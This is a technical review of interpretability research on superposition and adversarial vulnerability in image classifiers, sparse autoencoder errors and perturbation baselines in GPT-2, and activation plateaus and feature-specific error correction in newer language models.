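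They also proved that two networks have the same best attacks if one is a rotated copy of the other. For a rotation Q, the second network has the encoder QE and the class vectors Qw_c. But its scores are (Qw_c) · (QEx) = w_c · Ex, the same as the first network's. The two networks compute the same function, so any attack on the inputs of one must work on the other. The 98 per cent figure therefore shows that strongly correlated data lead different training runs to nearly the same function. The experiment still links the data to the attacks that work, which a comparison with random directions on a single network cannot do.

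An attack on activations can fail on a second network even if it depends on a feature that both networks have. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, studied two networks that compute the same function but whose activations differ by a random rotation. An activation vector optimised on the first network has, on average, no effect on the second. If the activation has H entries, the typical size of the effect is 1/√H of the original, no larger than that of a random direction. They also trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Perturbations of the images worked about as well on new classifiers as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well, while perturbations of hidden layers transferred much worse. Transfer is therefore a fair test of structure in activation attacks only once researchers have aligned the two activation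 spaces.

### Predicting attacks on vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, and inserted a bottleneck before the last layer. A real image has no separate input for each class, so they compared a predicted and an observed profile, each a list with one entry per class. The predicted entry for class c is w_c · (w_t − w_s), which depends only on the weights of the last layer. The observed entry is the dot product of the perturbation with the gradient of that class's score, which measures how far the perturbation pushes the image towards the class.

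The comparison excludes the source and target classes because they would inflate the correlation. Any successful attack raises the target's score relative to the source's, and the predicted profile is positive for the target and negative for the source by construction. Suppose the target and source have values of 3 and −3 in both profiles, while the other eight classes have values that are unrelated between the profiles, with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation across all ten classes would still be about 18/26, or 0.69. Excluding the two classes tests whether the theory predicts the attack's side effects on the other classes.

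The table gives the average correlation across successful attacks on three collections of small photographs.

| Bottleneck width as a share of the number of classes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

For example, one attack that changed an image's classification from "truck" to "car" also pushed the image towards "ship" and away from "horse", as expected from the overlaps.

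Poor accuracy does not explain the trend. The narrowest CIFAR-10 transformers were only 58.7 per cent accurate on clean images, compared with 89.3 per cent for the widest. But ResNet-50, an older convolutional design, was at least 94.5 per cent accurate at every width, and its correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33. Stevinson and colleagues also trained transformers without a bottleneck, using increasingly strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As the penalty increased, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95 per cent of the variance in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

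These correlations should be compared with the average that a random successful attack would give, which is above zero. The last layer is linear, so each entry of the observed profile is approximately w_c · Δh, where Δh is the movement of the bottleneck activation. Both profiles are therefore dot products with the same class vectors, and any successful attack must move h in a direction that favours the target over the source. In a plane, half of all directions favour the target. If the class vectors are spread evenly, a direction drawn at random from that half gives an average correlation of about 2/π, or 0.64. The CIFAR-10 result of 0.89, from a two-dimensional bottleneck, is only moderately higher. In the 20 dimensions of the narrowest CIFAR-100 bottleneck, the same calculation gives less than 0.2, so the observed 0.61 is better evidence for the theory than the 0.89 from CIFAR-10.

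The calculation also helps explain the fall to 0.16. With ten dimensions, the ten class vectors can be nearly orthogonal, so the predicted profile is close to zero for every class except the source and target, which leaves little to correlate. The theory predicts this fall, but so would any account in which attacks move the activation roughly from the source towards the target.

### Overlap that recurs between training runs

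Ten vectors in a plane must overlap, whatever the network has learned. In the narrowest CIFAR-10 transformers, the average absolute cosine between class vectors was 0.61, close to the 0.64 average for random directions in a plane, so the amount of overlap is not a sign of learning.

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the same pairs of classes overlap in networks trained from different random seeds. They correlated the tables of cosines between class vectors across seeds and compared the results with those for random Gaussian weights. For CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.99 in the narrowest bottleneck and 0.80 in the widest, far above what random weights produce. With random weights, class vectors would overlap just as much, but the overlapping pairs would differ from one network to another. The high correlation across seeds rules out an accidental arrangement and suggests that the pattern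 comes from the images. For instance, the vector for "cat" is closer to the one for "dog" than to most others.

The pattern disappeared when Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer pretrained on millions of other photographs. It classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and its class vectors were about equally spaced, in an order that changed from run to run. They conclude that the networks trained only on CIFAR-10 arrange their classes alike because they confuse the same pairs. The overlap may therefore predict which attacks work without causing them to work. Cats and dogs look alike, and this resemblance may both draw their class vectors together and mean that changing an image to look more like a dog also raises the score for "cat".

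### Corrupted images as a test of general fragility

A narrow bottleneck might make a network worse overall, and worse networks might break more easily under any disturbance. To test this, Stevinson and colleagues compared accuracy under attack with accuracy on CIFAR-10 images altered by 15 common corruptions, such as blur, noise and weather effects. The attack could change each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

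| Relative bottleneck width | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Attacked accuracy (%) | Corrupted ÷ clean | Attacked ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57.6 | 50.2 | 11.5 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 12.9 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 87.5 | 74.8 | 13.4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 89.1 | 77.2 | 13.8 | 0.87 | 0.15 |

Accuracy on corrupted images rises and falls with clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack is low at every width. Stevinson and colleagues argue that a general loss of capacity would have reduced both kinds of robustness together, and conclude that the attacks depend on a specific geometric weakness.

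The comparison rules out the simplest version of general fragility, since the networks keep about 86 per cent of their accuracy on blurred and noisy images but no more than 20 per cent under attack. But corruptions and attacks differ in more than one way. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), Hendrycks and Dietterich, who designed the corruption tests, describe corruption robustness as average-case performance and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance. The law that Fawzi and colleagues proved predicts a large gap between robustness to random noise and to chosen perturbations even in a linear classifier, so such a gap can arise without overlapping features.

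Earlier work also gives little reason to expect robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions to change together. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded that they are independent. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports no agreement in the literature on whether training against attacks also protects a network from corruptions. If one often changes without the other for reasons unrelated to superposition, then seeing this happen here is weak evidence for superposition.

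The more serious difficulty is that widening the transformers' bottleneck cut the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12, but raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 percentage points. As a share of clean accuracy, it fell from 20 to 15 per cent. If overlap caused most of the vulnerability, the transformers should have become much more robust, as the small linear networks did. The attack defeated most networks at every width, so it may have been too strong to reveal a difference. A range of weaker attacks would test this. On the present evidence, overlap in the last layer influences which classes an attack disturbs, but nobody has shown that it causes most of the failures. The remaining vulnerability could come from overlap in earlier layers or from something else.

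Stevinson and colleagues set a similar limit, claiming that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation, and they suggest that superposition may be the main weakness in networks with too little capacity and a secondary one in others.

### Changing superposition and changing robustness

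Other researchers have tried to settle the causal question by changing either superposition or robustness and measuring the effect on the other. The idea goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which found that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks when superposition formed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended these experiments with networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them.

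Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was present, because networks pack in more features when each one is rare. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip when the network arranged features in opposite pairs. Changing feature frequency also changes the data, but they argue that this should, if anything, hide the effect, since rarer features leave fewer paths for an attack. They then tested whether making networks more robust reduces superposition, by training them on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same feature frequency, these networks had fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones, and the network they examined closely had about half the average overlap of its ordinary counterpart. The networks trained on attacks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted, so the number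 of features per dimension does not fully explain robustness.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) repeated the second intervention with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Networks trained on attacks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every frequency tested. The strong features were 30 times larger than the weak ones, so each weak feature contributed about 900 times less to the squared error, and a small perturbation could easily mask it. Adversarial training may therefore reduce superposition as a side effect of discarding weak features. If so, a fall in superposition after such training does not show that superposition caused the original vulnerability.

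Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to measure superposition indirectly. They found that the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust ResNet18 classifiers more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. Shi and colleagues caution that other differences between the classifiers could affect reconstruction. Gorton and Lewis also found that images attacked with PGD activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features in the last stage as clean images. Other unfamiliar images might do the same, so this comparison needs a control using images with equally large random changes.

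Results from a different measure contradict the simple prediction that robust networks have less superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues estimated the effective number of features from how evenly activity is spread across an autoencoder's features. Adversarial training reduced this number by up to 60 per cent in tasks with ten classes but increased it up to twofold in tasks with two. In ResNet18, it fell by up to half in the early layers and grew up to fourfold in the deepest layers. Both measures depend on how well an autoencoder recovers the network's features, so the disagreement could come from the networks or from the autoencoders.

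## Sparse autoencoder errors in GPT-2: a better baseline changes the verdict

Gorton and Lewis judged superposition in image classifiers by how accurately a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could reproduce the classifiers' activations. In language models, researchers have also studied the effects of small errors in this reproduction. An SAE approximates an activation x as SAE(x). Replacing x with SAE(x) in the model adds the vector SAE(x) − x to the activation, so each reconstruction error is a perturbation. If the SAE has captured what the model uses, this perturbation should do little harm.

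In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers and 768 entries per activation, by comparing each reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from x. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) recount in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that the reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than the random points did, which puzzled other researchers. The KL divergence from the original predictions was about 2 to 4.5 times as large, depending on the layer, and Gurnee called the errors pathological. SAEs tend to return vectors that are too short, but this did not explain the gap, because shortening x to the length of SAE(x) without changing its direction hardly affected the predictions.

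A month later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey used a similar comparison to argue in favour of SAEs. Lindsey trained an SAE on a four-layer transformer, took features that were active on a given text, and removed or doubled each one. These changes raised the model's loss more than random perturbations of the same size, and Lindsey concluded that SAE features are "levers" for influencing the output. Lindsey took a strong effect as a merit of the features, though Gurnee had taken it as a fault in the errors. Both conclusions depended on how strong an effect one should expect from a perturbation of that size.

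Both researchers used isotropic random directions as a baseline, and both recognized its weakness. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the model may barely respond to movement in directions where they hardly vary. An SAE learns from real activations, so its features probably lie mostly in the directions where they vary most. Isotropic noise is spread evenly across all 768 dimensions, including directions the model may barely respond to. Lindsey called it arguably a weak baseline and also tried a stronger one.

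Lindsey also found that removing a feature did much more damage than doubling it. If a feature adds the vector v to an activation, removing it adds −v and doubling it adds another v. The two changes have the same length and lie along the same line, so matching the norm, or even the axis, leaves out something that affects the damage.

### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tried to make the random baseline more realistic. They drew random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as GPT-2 small's activations. Directions built from these vectors affected the model much more than isotropic ones did, so Heimersheim and Mendel dropped isotropic noise as a baseline.

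They then perturbed the last token's activation early in the model, starting from either a real activation or one of the random vectors. In one version, they rotated the starting vector towards a random direction while keeping its length constant. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees when they started from a real activation, but it began to rise immediately when they started from a random vector. They called the flat stretch around a real activation an activation plateau.

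They explained the plateaus as error correction, because a network that computes with features in superposition needs some way to suppress the interference between them. A random push adds a little interference to thousands of features at once, and the network can suppress all of it. A push concentrated on a few features should exceed what the network can suppress at a smaller size. They also allowed for a more mundane explanation, that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution".

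They tested the prediction about concentrated pushes by moving real activations towards either another real activation or a random one with matched covariance. The activations left the plateau earlier when moved towards a real activation. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) repeated this comparison in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* with 1,000 perturbations of each kind. The output changed fastest at an average perturbation length of 20.6 towards real activations and 26.2 towards random ones.

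Plateaus make a comparison at a single length hard to interpret. At a length of 23, a direction that leaves the plateau at 20.6 has already had most of its effect, while one that leaves it at 26.2 has had very little. The ratio of the two effects could be very large, even though the second direction needs only 28 per cent more length. A straight-line approximation based on the gradient also fails, because the output barely changes at first and then changes abruptly. Researchers need the whole curve of effect against length to tell whether one direction is much more powerful than another or only slightly more powerful.

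### Five baselines at the same length

Lee and Heimersheim found a mistake in the improved baseline. Heimersheim and Mendel had defined each direction as a target activation minus the original activation, so moving along it adds the target and subtracts the original. Moving along an SAE feature direction does not subtract the original, so the comparison is biased against SAE features.

Every perturbation in their experiments has the form

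x + αd, with d = v/|v|,

where x is the original activation and α is the length. The baselines differ only in how the experimenter chooses v. Let u be an isotropic random vector, let y₁ and y₂ be real activations from other text, and let c₁ and c₂ be random draws from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. Lee and Heimersheim compared five choices, including two new ones, which they called mixtures.

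| Baseline | v | Subtracts the original? | Changed predictions in the example below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | u | No | 19% |
| Covariance-matched difference | c₁ − x | Yes | 79% |
| Covariance-matched mixture | c₁ − c₂ | No | 45% |
| Real difference | y₁ − x | Yes | 50% |
| Real mixture | y₁ − y₂ | No | 25% |

The last column comes from an invented model whose activations have two entries. The entries vary independently around zero, with standard deviations of 10 for the first and 1 for the second. The original activation is (10, 1), and the model changes its prediction only if the first entry falls below 5. Every perturbation has length 6, so it changes the prediction only if it points within about 34 degrees of the negative first axis.

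An isotropic direction is equally likely to point anywhere, and 67 of the 360 degrees lead to success, so it succeeds 19 per cent of the time. A covariance-matched mixture usually lies close to the first axis, because activations vary along that axis, but it points up as often as down and succeeds 45 per cent of the time. A covariance-matched difference also lies close to the first axis, but it points down whenever the target's first entry is below 10, which happens in 84 per cent of draws. Nearly all of these downward pushes are steep enough to succeed, so the success rate is 79 per cent.

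Real activations may not follow a normal distribution. Suppose their first entry in this model is always 10 or −10, with equal probability, which leaves the mean and covariance unchanged. A real difference then leaves the first entry unchanged if the target and the original share the same value there, and points almost straight down if they don't, so it succeeds half of the time. A real mixture points down in a quarter of draws. Real activations make weaker baselines than normal ones in this example, but a different arrangement could reverse the order.

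Two perturbations of equal length can therefore differ in how realistic they are, and the baselines bias the comparison in opposite ways. Much of isotropic noise lies in directions that barely affect the model, so the effect of any vector learned from data seems large by comparison. Perturbing along a difference direction removes information that the model is using, which makes the same vector's effect seem small.

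The first error can easily be as large as the gap Gurnee measured. Suppose GPT-2 small's activations varied equally in 77 of their 768 dimensions and were constant in the rest, and that the model responded only to those 77. An isotropic vector would have about a tenth of its squared length in those dimensions, while a covariance-matched mixture would have all of it there. For small perturbations, KL divergence grows with the square of the movement in those dimensions, so the mixture would have about ten times the effect, even though it doesn't point at any feature.

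### The corrected comparison

Lee and Heimersheim perturbed the activations entering layer 6 of GPT-2 small at every token of 16,000 passages of web text, about 2 million tokens in total. They varied the length of the perturbation from 0 to 101. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are 81.59 apart on average. They plotted the mean KL divergence between the original and perturbed predictions against the perturbation's length. They got the same result when they repeated the comparison of baselines on 15 million tokens.

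On average, difference directions changed the predictions more than the corresponding mixtures, for both real and covariance-matched vectors. Mixtures had a much larger effect than isotropic noise. In the forum version of their report, difference directions also had a larger effect than mixtures at layer 2, but the gap nearly vanished when they measured the effect by how far the activations moved at layer 11 instead of by KL divergence.

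The results also weakened Heimersheim and Mendel's evidence that models are especially sensitive to directions defined by real activations. Real differences had a larger effect than covariance-matched differences, as they had reported, but real mixtures and covariance-matched mixtures had almost the same effect. Heimersheim, who worked on both projects, later wrote in a note added to the earlier report that the choice of baseline might largely explain its result on sensitive directions.

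Both of the original directions subtracted x, so the subtraction alone cannot explain why one worked better. Where the perturbations end may also matter. At full length, a real difference replaces x with y₁, an activation the model produced from actual text. A covariance-matched difference ends at an artificial vector, and both mixtures keep x and add something to it. Moving towards a real activation might change the output sooner because it leads to another plateau, rather than because the direction itself is special.

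Lee and Heimersheim then reran Gurnee's test. SAE reconstructions again changed the predictions much more than isotropic noise at the same distance. But the two mixtures produced KL divergences generally close to those of the reconstructions. At layer 6, this held for several SAEs that used different numbers of features per activation. Most of the apparent pathology had come from comparing the errors with noise that had little effect on the model.

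In some of GPT-2's layers, SAE reconstructions did more damage than covariance-matched mixtures, and in others they did less. Lee and Heimersheim did not know whether this variation came from the baseline, the SAEs or something peculiar to certain layers. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, later summarised the follow-up work as showing that the effect "disappears" with a better baseline, a stronger claim than these results support.

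Gurnee also argued that SAE errors are systematic, which can be true even if they do no unusual damage for their length. This part of the claim has held up. Engels and colleagues found that in newer models from the Gemma and Llama families, a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector.

This dependence on the original activation also complicates the mixture baseline. When an SAE misses a feature that is present in x, its reconstruction removes that feature, whereas a mixture is drawn independently of x. Lindsey's experiment suggests that removal is especially harmful, so SAE errors should do somewhat more damage than mixtures of the same length, even if missing features are the SAE's only fault. At layer 6 they did about the same damage, so the mixture baseline probably does not make SAEs look better than they are there.

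### Feature directions against the same baselines

The better baseline also weakens the evidence that pushing activations along SAE features has an unusually large effect. Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along features chosen at random from those that were inactive in a passage. For every SAE they tested, the average effect was larger than that of isotropic noise. Compared with covariance-matched mixtures, the effect was larger for some SAEs and smaller for others, depending on how they had trained the SAE and on its L0, the average number of features it uses to represent an activation.

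SAEs with a lower L0 had more influential features, possibly because using fewer features forces an SAE to find the ones that matter most to the model. The forum version raises a possibility less favorable to SAEs, that these features lie closer to the directions in which activations vary most. A covariance-matched mixture is more likely than isotropic noise to have a component in those directions, but it is not matched to any particular feature. Testing the second explanation would require comparing each feature with random directions along which activations vary by the same amount.

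Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions as well as, or instead of, its activations. At a similar L0, features from the purely end-to-end version had less effect than those from ordinary SAEs, even though one might expect this training to find the most influential features. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that these features are spread more evenly over all directions, including ones that real activations rarely use.

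The reconstruction errors of end-to-end SAEs show why testing at a single perturbation length can mislead. When Lee and Heimersheim extended the error vectors of ordinary SAEs, the KL divergence curves stayed close to the curve for the covariance-matched mixture. For end-to-end SAEs, the KL divergence remained low until a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. These errors would look harmless at length 30 but could look destructive at length 80.

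These curves are all averages over tokens. Lee and Heimersheim also looked at some individual curves, where mixtures generally changed the output more than isotropic noise, but the pattern was less clear. An average KL divergence can also hide where each plateau ends, since a few early jumps and many small, gradual changes can produce the same mean.

### Plateaus in newer models

The dispute over sensitive directions did not undermine the evidence for plateaus. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found plateaus in two newer families of models, OLMo and Qwen2, by moving in small steps from one prompt's activation to another's. In one pair, both prompts began "The house at the end of the street was", but one ended with "very" and the other with "in". The output stayed nearly constant, changed suddenly partway, and then stayed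 nearly constant again. For closely related prompts, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed at a fairly steady rate.

In models with random weights, the change was close to steady even between unrelated prompts. These models are a more useful control than random noise because they show that the architecture alone does not produce plateaus. The jumps grew sharper with training and with model size. Gemma was an exception among the models Janiak and colleagues examined. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) has since reported plateaus in six larger models, including Gemma-2-9B. Its controls were averaged real mixtures, or random-difference directions.

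Work in 2025 traced plateaus mainly to the feedforward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. When researchers held the outputs of these layers fixed in GPT-2 Large, the plateaus disappeared, but holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. Each layer also flattened the plateaus a little further. A perturbation's effect therefore depends on how many layers lie between where researchers add it and where they measure the output, so they have to use the same two points for the tested vector and its control.

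Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, examined the regions around real activations in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. They moved an activation along a circle, keeping its length constant, and measured how fast the output of the next few layers changed. Two real activations usually sat in separate basins, where the output changed slowly, with a region of rapid change between them. Two random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations usually shared one basin.

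They also used the basins to steer Llama 3.1 8B. They added a vector that pushes English text towards Chinese, choosing its strength for each token so that the activation landed at the bottom of the neighbouring basin. On web text not used for tuning, the model's most probable next token was Chinese 77.9 per cent of the time, compared with 74.8 per cent for the best fixed strength. The gain is modest, but the basins were evidently informative about how strongly to steer.

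Finlayson and colleagues also show how much covariance-matched vectors can differ from real activations. Real activations usually grow slightly longer as they pass through a layer, while covariance-matched vectors often shrink. The researchers tried to tell the two apart from this change in length alone. Their score was the probability that a randomly chosen real activation grows more than a randomly chosen covariance-matched vector, so guessing would score 0.5. At the best layer of each model, the scores were 0.965 for Qwen, 0.983 for Llama and 0.997 for OLMo. At the last layer tested in Qwen, the score was 0.478.

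A covariance-matched vector can thus resemble a real activation at one layer but not at another. If GPT-2 behaves similarly, this might explain some of the variation between layers that Lee and Heimersheim found. Real mixtures can have the same problem, because x + y₁ − y₂ may also be a vector that no text has produced. Experimenters could check by measuring the growth in length after both the tested perturbation and its control, then comparing the effects of pairs that are equally natural inputs to later layers.

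## Testing whether a model favours particular directions over their mixtures

In the GPT-2 experiments, the conclusion about a direction depended on which baseline the researchers compared it with. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reduced this dependence by comparing candidate directions with mixtures of those directions. If a language model treats wealth and gender as separate features, a perturbation halfway between the two directions should affect it less than a perturbation of the same size along either one. If the model is only sensitive to changes in general, the halfway perturbation should affect it just as much.

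The prediction builds on the error-correction account of plateaus, whose theoretical basis is *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024). If a network suppresses interference but preserves its features, it must respond differently to feature directions than to others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction. Heimersheim and Mendel had already conjectured that a pure feature direction would disturb a model sooner than the same direction with a little of another mixed in. Their early check was inconclusive because it covered mixtures with only two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional space.

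### Measuring the exponent

Let a be an activation and d a candidate direction. Remove the part of d that lies along a, and scale the rest to length 1 to get u. Rotating a towards u by an angle α gives

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · |a| u,

which has the same length as a at every angle. In their main experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured how far the activation at layer 40 moved. They took the median over 30 five-token snippets of web text. Because real activations sit on plateaus, the distance stays small at first and then rises. The plateau-breaking angle is the angle at which it crosses a threshold.

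They set the threshold separately for each pair of directions, at half the smaller of the two maximum responses, so that both directions could reach it. They had first tried one threshold for all directions, but the most responsive direction could be about 70 times as responsive as the least, and many fits failed.

To test mixtures, they made the two directions perpendicular and rotated the activation towards cos φ · u₁ + sin φ · u₂, where φ = 45° gives an equal mixture. If the pure directions break the plateau at α₁ and α₂, the model they fitted says that a mixture breaks it at the angle α that satisfies

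(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1.

This equation describes a superellipse, a curve that is a circle when p = 2 and approaches a square as p grows. For the wealth and gender directions, the best fit was p = 2.40. The equation scales each direction by its own breaking angle, so p does not depend on how sensitive the model is to either direction.

Suppose both pure directions break the plateau at 30 degrees. For an equal mixture, the equation reduces to

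sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin 30°.

With p = 2, the mixture also breaks the plateau at 30 degrees. With p = 2.42 it takes 32.1 degrees, and with p = 3, 34.1 degrees. As p grows without limit, the angle approaches 45 degrees, because the plateau then breaks only when the push along one of the two directions is enough by itself.

### Why an ordinary gradient predicts an exponent of 2

For a small perturbation v, the later activation moves by approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each entry of the later activation changes with each entry of the earlier one. The squared distance is

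|Jv|² = vᵀ(JᵀJ)v,

which is a quadratic function of v. Every quadratic function Q satisfies

Q(u₁ + u₂) + Q(u₁ − u₂) = 2Q(u₁) + 2Q(u₂).

Once scaled to length 1, the two equal mixtures are therefore exactly as effective, on average, as the two pure directions. An ordinary gradient can make a chosen vector more effective than random noise, but it cannot make two directions more effective than both of their mixtures.

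A quadratic response also cannot single out more features than there are dimensions. Suppose three features lie in a plane, 60 degrees apart, and the response is the sum of the squared projections onto them. A unit push along one feature gives 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.5. A unit push midway between two neighbours gives 3/4 + 3/4 + 0, which is also 1.5, as does a unit push in any other direction in the plane. In d dimensions, d perpendicular axes and a sensitivity for each fully describe a quadratic response, so a network with more features than dimensions has too few axes to give each feature its own. Even when features are perpendicular, a mixture can have a higher sensitivity than one of them. If two axes have sensitivities of 4 and 1, their equal mixture has a sensitivity of 2.5.

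An exponent above 2 removes this limit, but the value can still be higher between features than along them. With an exponent of 3, the example in the plane gives 1.25 along a feature and 1.30 midway between two. The value along a feature is the larger one only when the exponent exceeds 4. Features that are nearly perpendicular, as they can be in a space with thousands of dimensions, interfere with one another much less.

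### Candidate directions and their controls

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built 33 directions from contrast pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Some of the directions separated English from another language or from computer code. Each direction was the average of at least 30 activation differences. Of the 528 possible pairs of directions, they kept the 318 with a cosine similarity below 0.1, since making two strongly overlapping directions perpendicular would change what they represent. They also tested the 33 most active features of an SAE.

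The third set of candidates came from MELBO, short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors". MELBO adds a vector of fixed length to the activations at an early layer and adjusts its direction by gradient ascent to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. It needs no labelled examples or target output, so it amounts to an untargeted attack on the model's internal state. Researchers have found that many of the resulting vectors steer the model towards recognisable behaviour.

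The optimiser selects MELBO directions for their sensitivity, so finding that the model is sensitive to them would prove nothing. The exponent only partly avoids this circularity, because if the optimiser finds two separate peaks in the model's response, the response must dip between them, which favours an exponent above 2. Separate peaks would still be informative, because a quadratic response can't have more than one, apart from its mirror image.

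Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used three kinds of directions as controls: isotropic random directions, the directions along which activations vary most (found by principal component analysis, or PCA), and random-difference directions. They made each random-difference direction by randomly pairing web snippets and averaging the differences in activations across 30 pairs. These directions are the strictest control because they have the covariance of real activations and come from the same subtraction and averaging as the contrast directions, but no concept separates the paired texts.

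| Directions | Mean exponent | 95% interval | Median | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast pairs | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

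The last column applies the formula for equal mixtures to the mean exponent, and gives the increase in sin α over a pure direction.

The interval for contrast pairs lies well above the one for random-difference directions, so neither the covariance of real activations nor the averaging explains the result. The evidence for MELBO is much weaker, because its interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps those of all three controls. The preference is also small, since even for contrast pairs an equal mixture needs only about 6 per cent more push than a pure direction.

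A high exponent does not necessarily mean high sensitivity. In earlier experiments on Gemma-2-9B, perturbations along SAE directions had to be about as large as random ones to break the plateau, while perturbations along contrast directions broke it at much smaller sizes.

The random-difference control could be stricter. The contrast prompts are short, carefully matched sentences, whereas the control uses arbitrary web text. Experimenters could instead take the same contrast pairs and flip the sign of a random half of the differences before averaging. The control would then use the same prompts and differ only in lacking the concept.

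A quadratic response could also produce some of these exponents if the effects of u₁ and u₂ partly cancelled downstream. The mixture u₁ + u₂ would then be weaker than either direction, and u₁ − u₂ would be stronger by the same amount. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim varied φ from 0 to 90 degrees, which includes u₁ + u₂ but not u₁ − u₂. A cancellation of 11 per cent would be enough to produce the 6 per cent delay. Random pairs should reinforce each other as often as they cancel, so their average exponent should stay near 2. Concept directions need not balance, because experimenters choose which way they point. For example, all the language directions run between English and something else. Nobody knows whether the net effect would raise or lower the exponent. A quadratic response could not explain exponents above 2 for both u₁ + u₂ and u₁ − u₂.

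### Tilted directions, other models and a network with known features

If the exponent reflects something about the concept directions, it should fall as the directions become less accurate. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the directions from 40 of the contrast pairs, each towards a random direction. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. This control is more informative than comparing two separate groups of directions, because it starts from the directions under test and changes only their alignment.

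They also varied the layers, the threshold, the source of the starting text and how they measured the response, and repeated the test in five more models, one each from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. The mean exponent for contrast pairs stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. These checks did not include the controls, so they would not have revealed it if random-difference directions also had an exponent of 2.3 in one of the other models.

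Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested a small network whose features they did know. It has 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features, and it removes noise from inputs in which two features are active. The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 along the true feature directions. In one example with 8,192 features, two features broke the plateau at lengths of about 4.1 and 4.3, while their equal mixture broke it at 4.70. With an exponent of 2, the mixture would have broken it at about 4.2. Random directions broke the plateau at 5.93.

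When they tilted the directions until their cosine similarity with the true features was about 0.8, the exponent fell to between 2.3 and 2.6. They conclude that the exponent of about 2.3 in language models may be lower than the exponent for the models' true features. That is possible, but an exponent of 2.3 would also be consistent with accurate directions in a model that only weakly favours features. The small network is a poor guide to the size of the effect because it has two layers and an unusual activation function, tanh³, that strongly suppresses small signals. The experiment shows that the test can detect error correction, but measuring how often it gives false positives would require a network without error correction.

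Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise the exponent, hoping to find features without labelled data. In preliminary experiments, they found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. They therefore regard an exponent above 2 as necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

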